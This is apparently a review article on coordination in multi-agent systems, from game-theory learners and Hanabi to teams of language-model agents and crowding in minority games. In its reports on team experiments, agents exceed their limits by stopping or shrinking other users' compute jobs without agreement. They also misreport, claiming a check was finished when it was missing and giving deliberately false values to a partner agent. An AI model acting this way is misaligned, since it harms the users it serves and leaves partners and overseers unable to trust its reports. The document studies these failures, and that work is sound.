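| Always C | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Always B | −30 | 7 | 0 |

C looks best to both agents at first, so they begin by playing it and earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, because Agent 1 can earn 6 by playing B while Agent 2 plays C. Claus and Boutilier found that Agent 1 eventually discovers this. Agent 2 then switches to B as well, and the pair earns 7. They stay there because switching to A alone would earn −30. If Agent 2 only ever played A or B, Agent 1 would need to expect A more than 73% of the time before A became its best choice.

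Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe the partner's actions and estimate a value for every pair of actions, but the extra information helped little. Such an agent can learn that both playing A gives a reward of 11, but it still weights each value by how often its partner has played the corresponding action, so it avoids A as long as its partner does. Both types of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if exploration decreases in the right way, but not necessarily the best one.

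Exploration also disrupts learning more in larger teams. If each of n agents independently explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, this happens in about 65% of rounds. A good action is therefore often penalized only because another agent was exploring, and an agent that reacts too quickly to the penalty will abandon the action.

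### Learning to discount a partner's mistakes

One remedy is to make the agents optimistic. An optimistic learner raises its estimate of an action after a good result but never lowers it after a bad one, because it assumes that its partner's exploration caused the bad result. Once the agents have played A together, each values A at 11 and keeps choosing it.

This works only if the payoffs are not random. In a variant of the climbing game, the joint action (B, B) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic agent values B at 14 and so prefers it to A. Matignon and colleagues compared several learning rules over 500 trials each. The table shows how often the agents learned to play A together.

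| Learning rule | Fixed payoffs | Random payoff for B, B | Random payoffs throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Frequency-based | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The hysteretic rule uses a higher learning rate when a reward is above its current estimate than when it is below, so it discounts penalties without ignoring them. The frequency-based rule records the average and best reward for each action, and gives the best reward more weight the more often it occurs. Once the partner plays A regularly, A regularly yields its best reward of 11, whereas B yields 14 at most half the time. The frequency-based rule did best, but it only suits games with the same payoff table every round.

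All these figures depend on exploration schedules that the researchers tuned by hand. In the related "penalty game", two outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the agents receive a penalty if each aims for a different one of the two best outcomes. With a penalty of 100, Claus and Boutilier considered the safe outcome virtually certain, yet Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learners to reach a best outcome in 97% of trials. They also found that changing one setting in the schedule could turn success into failure. A designer who doesn't know the rewards in advance has no reliable way to choose that setting.

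### Conventions that outsiders cannot follow

A team that finds an excellent joint strategy may still be unable to work with anyone else. The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colour or rank, and try to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum score of 25.

Researchers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and the agents invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Any other colour would have worked just as well, so a separately trained team will probably choose a different code.

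*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because the reward is higher, but two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever.

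Their method, other-play, finds the tenth lever by changing the training objective. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the team's expected score when the agents use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers, so an agent that relies on one of them matches its partner only a ninth of the time even in training. The tenth lever keeps its place. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every game, and a code based on "blue" stops working.

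Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and had each pair play 10,000 games. Some agents had the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
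| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column does not predict the differences in the second. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task encourages agents to act on what a hint literally reveals about the cards.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but people still lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent.

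Other-play removes only conventions that relabelling disrupts. One other-play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents also tend to adopt a code based on rank. By then, other-play no longer had the best score with unfamiliar partners. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it assumes that the partner's designers use it too. In the lever game, an other-play agent earns nothing with a self-play partner because that partner never picks the tenth lever.

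Developers of language-model teams initially avoided much of this problem by writing each agent's role by hand. Epoch AI forecast in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) that labs would soon train models to coordinate instead. If models practise only with copies of themselves, this training could bring back private codes.

### How language models agree on a name

Copies of one language model have an advantage over separately trained Hanabi agents because they start with the same tendencies. Recent experiments have tested whether such copies can coordinate when each interacts with a series of random partners it has no information about.

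Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 LLM agents play the naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they differed. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and the prompt never mentioned a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the group still agreed on a single letter, and three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

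All the letters were equally good, but some became the convention far more often than others. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M and examined how one model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose at each step.

1. With an empty memory, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.
2. In the second interaction, agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. The overall split was still even, with 48.7% for M.
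3. In the third interaction, the share for M rose to 56.3%. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time. Agents that had failed first with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time.

From then on, agents saw M more often in successful interactions, so they became more likely to choose it again. A test of the model's first choice would have found no bias.

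In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 11 word pairs and found that interaction could even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" while GPT and Llama groups chose "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. Groups that each use a different model can therefore end up with incompatible conventions, much like separately trained Hanabi teams.

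Larger groups were also more predictable. Between "White" and "African", GPT groups chose "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for very large groups. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i moves to memory k after meeting one with memory j, then

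dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the second counts those arriving. The equation contains no randomness, so the same start always leads to the same outcome. In a small group, however, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to adopt the weaker word.

This suggests a way to detect collective bias before deployment. Flint and colleagues built their simulations by questioning a single agent about every memory it could have, which gives the probabilities Pₖ. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories to test. With ten words there are 100⁵, or ten billion, so for richer tasks it is more practical to run the group and observe the result.

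### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming game is well known, so a model may be reproducing a published result from its training data. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game does not prove that a model plays it from memory, and that the bias differs between models. Their original study also found biased agreement on random six-character strings. Training on the published result could explain why models agree on a name, but not why they favour a particular one.

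*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the game with 12 smaller open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. At first every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and agents agreed mostly because they shared a preference among the names, not because they negotiated. In a later test, each agent got its own shuffled list. With seven of the eight models tested this way, agents still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long and showed signs of negotiating. With the eighth, they agreed in only two of three runs.

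Agreement was also fragile. Bin Tareaf found that presenting the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence cut one model's rate of forming conventions from 90% to zero, a drop that memory of the game does not obviously explain.

### Overturning a convention

After a group has agreed on a name, a committed minority that always uses another name can sometimes convert everyone else. Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding such minorities to groups in full agreement. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Names that groups tended to choose when they had no convention yet were harder to displace. In one case, agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed minority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

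A committed minority can help a group abandon a bad convention, but attackers can also use one to overturn a good convention. The size of the minority required depends on which agents interact with each other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents using stored probabilities from four models. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to change the convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. A designer could therefore make an attack harder by controlling which agents may occupy the hubs.

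Tests in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how well a group resists having its convention overturned. For Phi-4, overturning the stronger name took a median of 29% of agents in such a group but only 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%. Fixed neighbours also changed which convention won. GPT groups of 10,000 choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when everyone could meet, but on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. Passaro and colleagues conclude that safety testers need to map the connections between agents as well as test the agents.

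## Failures of shared work in teams of language-model agents

Agents in a naming game succeed as soon as they pick the same word. Most shared work is harder, because each agent makes a different part of one product and the parts must fit together. Researchers often study such work with software tasks, since programmers already have tools for merging code and automatic tests for checking whether the result works.

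### Two agents, one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, both agents started from the same code and each had to add a different feature. The two features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the researchers' own solutions changed the code in conflicting ways. Each agent worked on a private copy, saw only its own assignment and could message its partner at any time. A program then merged the two copies, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

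Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that divided two features between them succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both. The total work was the same, so the lower success rate came from dividing it. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, yet removing the message tool did not significantly change the pairs' success rate. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines. Conflicts arose in 29% of runs that began with a message setting out a plan, compared with 52% of the others. But a clean merge shows only that the agents edited different places. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

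Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% | One agent said where it would insert code, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist |
| An agent broke a promise | 32% | An agent reported a check as finished, but the merged code did not contain it |
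| The agents failed to exchange information | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

Each agent worked on a private copy, so neither could check what the other claimed to have done. Khatua and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training makes this worse because models learn to resist claims they cannot verify. That resistance protects them against users who mislead them, but an agent in this position has to rely on its partner's word. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Zhu adds that models "are trained not to use language in a social manner". The pairs that succeeded tended to make specific commitments, such as an exact range of lines for each agent, and to confirm them.

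On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is likely if each added agent also brings another feature that has to work. If features failed independently at the two-agent rate, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another, although the tasks came from only three groups of related features.

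### When each agent serves a different user

While the agents in CooperBench had to produce one working program, agents that act for different people may share only a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each agent served one user. Its 77 scenarios cover four environments, and 74 of them form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Unlike the contradictory orders that led Anthropic's agents to sabotage one another, the users' competing requests left room for compromise, so the failures lie between miscoordination and conflict.

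In the compute environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the jobs together exceeded the shared budget. In the merge queue, four users wanted code changes accepted before a release, but there was too little time to test them all. In the clinic, agents for urgent patients had to find same-day appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible outcome.

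| Environment | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Opus 5: 64%, Sonnet 5: 32% | Opus 5: 30%, Sonnet 5: 12% |
| Merge queue | Opus 5: 92%, Sonnet 5: 93% | Opus 5: 81%, Sonnet 5: 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5: 84%, Sonnet 5: 74% | Opus 5: 71%, Sonnet 5: 65% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

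The teams failed in different ways, so they needed different fixes. In the compute environment, many agents stalled. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%, which leaves fewer than two active agents in a team of sixteen. The share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at total output would favour behaviour that users would probably object to.

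Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results for Claude teams of every size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the merge queue, knowing the priorities mattered more than having a lead. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priority order did about as well without a lead as with one, and teams with a lead reached 97% of the best outcome.

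The clinic teams often had the information they needed but failed to use it. In scenarios where a patient's details were spread over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice. Messages even seemed to lower the success rate, perhaps because all agents could already read shared patient notes. In the same runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them.

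Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, above the coordinators' scores, when the teams were instructed never to pass an urgent patient on to an alternative, to act on information that comes through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The coordinators did not have these extra instructions, so the result does not show that a team beats an equally well-instructed single agent.

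The personal assistants failed because the agent placing the order often acted before reading its messages. Other agents sent it the special request in at least 94% of runs, but the message had entered its context before it placed the order in only 47 to 67%. When it had, the order included the request in 56 to 68% of runs, compared with 19 to 36% otherwise. Letting only a lead place the order did not help, because a lead can also act before reading its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 46% succeeded without changes and 73% succeeded with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

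All these fixes need someone with authority over the whole system. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared workspace may have no lead and no common instructions, because each user brings an agent without consulting the others.

### Larger teams and merged code

Anthropic tested larger teams by asking groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the main version.

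Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that were merged and how much code agents shared. For each file an agent worked on, code sharing is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's score is the average across its files, weighted by the proportion of each file it wrote. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score 0.18.

| Models | Pull requests merged in large groups | Code sharing |
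|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so a high merge rate can mean that agents have learned to work separately.

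None of the groups produced a good game. The games ran too fast or too slowly for people, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning roles, or naming one agent as chief executive, made little difference. A lead in the compute environment could rank jobs by value, but a chief executive with poor taste in games could not provide a similar ranking.

### Decisions that ignore what members know

Some teams have to make a decision together. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, groups of four agents usually failed to choose the right option with most models, even though their members' combined facts favoured it. This can happen when agents discuss only the facts they all know. Suppose all four agents know three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows one fact in favour of candidate B that the others don't. Each agent starts with three facts for A and one for B, and will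 keep favouring A unless the agents share the four facts for B that they hold between them.

Four agents voting at random would give the right option a majority 31% of the time. Groups of most models were right in 17 to 36% of episodes, so they did little better than chance, and some did worse.

Agents that gave more weight to claims made by only one agent would do better in the group experiment, but they would also be easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, one agent made routing decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 also did best in the group experiment, with about 85%, so a model can get better at using such claims and at resisting deception.

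Even agents whose main goal is the team's success may distort what they pass on. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones that chose which cells of a map to explore. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Only Agent 1 knew the cells' true values, and it reported values to Agent 2, which chose first. Across eight trials, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Agent 2 took the cell worth 1, and Agent 1 took the cell worth 2. The team's total would have been the same if Agent 1 had reported honestly and the two had swapped cells, so the shared goal gave Agent 1 no reason to be truthful.

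Huang and colleagues also found that teams could stay deadlocked when members had different constraints and nobody had the power to decide. Adding an agent that only summarised the discussion did not break the deadlock.

The study's most surprising result is that teams did worst when their instructions only partly specified each agent's job, because the partial assignments clashed with the agents' own attempts to organise. Teams did well when the instructions specified each job clearly, because the agents followed them, and when the instructions were very vague, because the agents divided the work themselves. A designer who adds some detail to a vague plan could therefore make the team worse. The study covers 15 kinds of failure with few trials of many of them, often between five and ten, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

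### Sorting the failures

The best-known classification of failures in teams of language-model agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied teams built with seven software frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists individual failures.

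| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.8% | An agent disobeys its task or role, repeats steps, or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input, or fails to ask for clarification |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | An agent stops too early, skips verification, or approves a wrong answer |

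Many of the failures above fit MAST's categories. The groups that never discussed their private facts count as withholding information, and the assistants that placed orders before reading their messages count as stopping too early. The compute teams in which most agents never acted do not clearly fit any category, possibly because frameworks such as ChatDev, which imitates a software company, give every agent a job.

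Other failures fit more than one category or none. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined teams that estimated probabilities. In one team, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view, which is a failure between agents. In another, later agents turned weak evidence into a confident estimate without checking it. A third team drifted toward a middle value, which no single MAST entry described well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact.

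According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of their study also found that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough. The study used models available in 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current ones. Newer evidence suggests that both kinds of improvement can help a lot. Mythos 5 groups far outperformed the others in the four-agent experiment, and three instructions largely fixed the clinic teams' problems.

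### Large teams that succeeded

Adding agents does not always make coordination worse. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that staff divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Staff also encouraged varied approaches, which matters because copies of one model tend to make nearly identical choices.

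After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used another AI tool to collect the groups' best ideas and pass them on. The winning group found its proof about 88 hours after the start. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the units of text that language models write). That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents apparently did most of their work between messages.

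Another success was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1995, and Anthropic announced the Lean version in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with occasional advice from a researcher about priorities. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work.

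The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could see which unproved statements were ready to work on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and that they caught several false ones early.

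Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the original team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. However, the researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the argument and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. Much of the work of dividing the problem was therefore done before they began.

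### Do separable work and automatic checking explain the difference?

One explanation is that large teams succeed when they can split the work into parts and a computer can check each part. Probability shows why both would matter. If each of n agents succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, while the chance that all succeed is pⁿ. With 100 agents that each have a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. But a product that needs 100 parts, each with a 99% chance of working, works only 37% of the time.

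A search for one good idea, as in the Navier–Stokes project, is closer to the first case. Software and long proofs are closer to the second. A checker helps because agents can retry a part until it works. If an agent succeeds half the time and gets ten independent tries, it completes its part 99.9% of the time, and a product that needs all 100 such parts works 91% of the time.

Lean also removes much of the trouble that pairs of agents had in CooperBench. A formal statement specifies exactly what a theorem provides, so one agent can build on it while another is still proving it, and any valid proof will fit. Two programmers who agree only on line numbers have no guarantee that their code will work together.

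The projects described so far, together with a search for security flaws, offer a rough test of the explanation.

| Project | Separable parts | Automatic check of parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Yes | No | About as efficient as separate agents |
| CooperBench | Partly | Not of the merged code | Half the solo success rate |
| Fantasy game | Partly | Not of its quality | Poor games |
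| Fermat, early attempts | Yes | Yes | Agents lost track of the project |
| Fermat, both later runs | Yes | Yes | Complete proofs |
| Navier–Stokes | Partly | Formal check afterwards | Complete proof |

The search for security flaws supports the idea that teams of agents do better when their work is separable. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to search 15 software projects, where one agent's oversight would not damage another's work. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. In the fantasy-game experiment, where the parts depended on one another, agents using the same model avoided conflict by sharing almost no code. Paliskara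 and colleagues cite a broader study of 260 configurations, in which Kim and colleagues found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the last.

The early Fermat attempts show that agents can fail even when their work is separable and can be checked automatically. Later teams divided the same task successfully, and Lean could check every proof, but the early agents failed until they had a reliable record of what was done and what remained. The 1,000-agent team had such a record in its database, while CooperBench agents had only their messages, which were often wrong.

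Automatic checking does not seem strictly necessary either. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code as they worked, but the full Lean version came afterwards and took another 17 hours. Business advice has no equivalent of Lean, but research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams acting as a business consultancy or a software firm reached more effective, though less ethical, solutions than a single agent.

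The successful projects also differ from the failures in other ways. They used newer models than CooperBench did, and people directed the Navier–Stokes agents and the first successful Fermat team. Moving to Prove2Me introduced the graph, faster checking and a searchable list of theorems together, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported what a single agent could have done with the same number of tokens. *MAC-Bench* (2026) makes that comparison on a smaller scale, giving a single agent and four team systems the same tools and token limits on 48 business and software tasks.

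## Crowding and conformity among agents that decide alike

Copies of one language model tend to make the same choices. This only wastes effort when they search for a proof, but it does more harm when they compete for limited capacity, because each agent then does best by choosing what the others avoid. This problem is called crowding, and it can occur among agents that never see one another's choices. Conformity occurs when agents copy one another until the group holds an opinion that most members would not choose alone.

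### The bar problem and the minority game

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it as a game in which N people decide each week whether to go to the bar, without talking to one another. Going is worthwhile only if attendance stays below a threshold, and people can predict attendance only from past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

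Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. If all agents follow the same deterministic rule and see the same history, they all lose.

### How correlation widens the swings in demand

Suppose each of N agents requests one unit of a resource with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i requests a unit and 0 otherwise, so total demand A is the sum of the Xᵢ.

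1. Average demand is Np, however the agents' choices are related.
2. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p).
3. If any two agents' choices have correlation r, their covariance is rp(1 − p).
4. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With N = 100 agents and p = 0.5, average demand is 50. If the agents choose independently, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If their choices have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.2, the variance is 25 × 20.8 = 520 and the standard deviation is about 23. A system with capacity for 60 would be overloaded in about 2% of rounds if choices are independent and in roughly a third of rounds if they are correlated.

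When agents' decisions are positively correlated, adding more agents cannot reduce the variance of the share that request below a fixed level. If each of N agents requests with probability p and any two decisions have correlation r, the variance is p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N], which approaches p(1 − p)r as N grows. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call this limit a risk floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. With 10,000 agents and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the share is half a percentage point if the agents choose independently and 22 points if r = 0.2.

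### Language models sharing a limited resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested groups of three or four language models on a version of Arthur's problem. In each round, every agent either requested one unit or held back. An agent earned a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise, it lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the capacity, the number of agents and the demand in recent rounds. Each had a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic.

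When four agents could request a resource with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. If each agent instead requested the resource at random half the time, they would overload it in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make the system less safe, although they acknowledge that personalities and added randomness also varied between runs.

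The scoring rule explains part of the excess over random choice. If the other three agents each request with probability p, a request wins when at most one of them requests, and holding back wins only when all three request. These chances are equal at p ≈ 0.65, which is the Nash equilibrium when all four agents use the same strategy. Agents that each requested independently with this probability would overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as expected of agents seeking points for themselves, and only the larger models did worse.

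Personality mattered even more. With three agents and capacity for one, groups of cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The contrarians were told to do the opposite of most people, but they all received the same instruction, so it could not set them apart from one another.

Mori and Johnson's measurements don't support their claim that correlated reasoning caused the overloads. Their diversity score is 3 for three uncorrelated agents and 1 for three identical ones. The groups they tested scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while agents flipping coins scored 2.80. The overloads occurred mostly because the agents requested too often. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time will overload a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds. Similarity can therefore raise average demand, when all agents adopt the same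 high rate, as well as make demand vary more.

After the runs, Mori and Johnson used a clustering program to sort the 154 agents into "tribes" by behaviour, so the term does not mean that any agent joined a group.

| Cluster | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Average longest run without a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
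| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

The assigned personalities partly explain this pattern. For example, 58% of the cautious agents fell into the conservative cluster. In a follow-up with seven very small models, Johnson (2026, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*) had agents form groups during play, but outside code supplied the rules for joining and leaving.

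### How alike the copies are

Anthropic's experiments give more direct evidence of near-identical choices. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". When each agent in a group had to build something impressive of its own choice, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

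In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests for 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. The agents' similarity is probably not the only cause, since agents with different habits also have a reason to ask more often once their rivals do.

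In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. When the instructions rewarded different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. The models could list plenty of alternatives, and their written reasoning often identified the right strategy, picking something obscure. But copies that reason alike can pick the same obscure answer.

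Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, found that the choices of copies of a strong model stayed correlated even in a repeated game, which gives agents more chances to diverge. They had 11 agents play the minority game for 100 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Eleven agents choosing at random would lose about 0.25 points each per round, because the losing side is always larger. Groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, lost 0.26, while groups of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40. The correlation between Pro agents was 0.16, for which the formula predicts a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of independent agents, and the measured ratio was 2.59.

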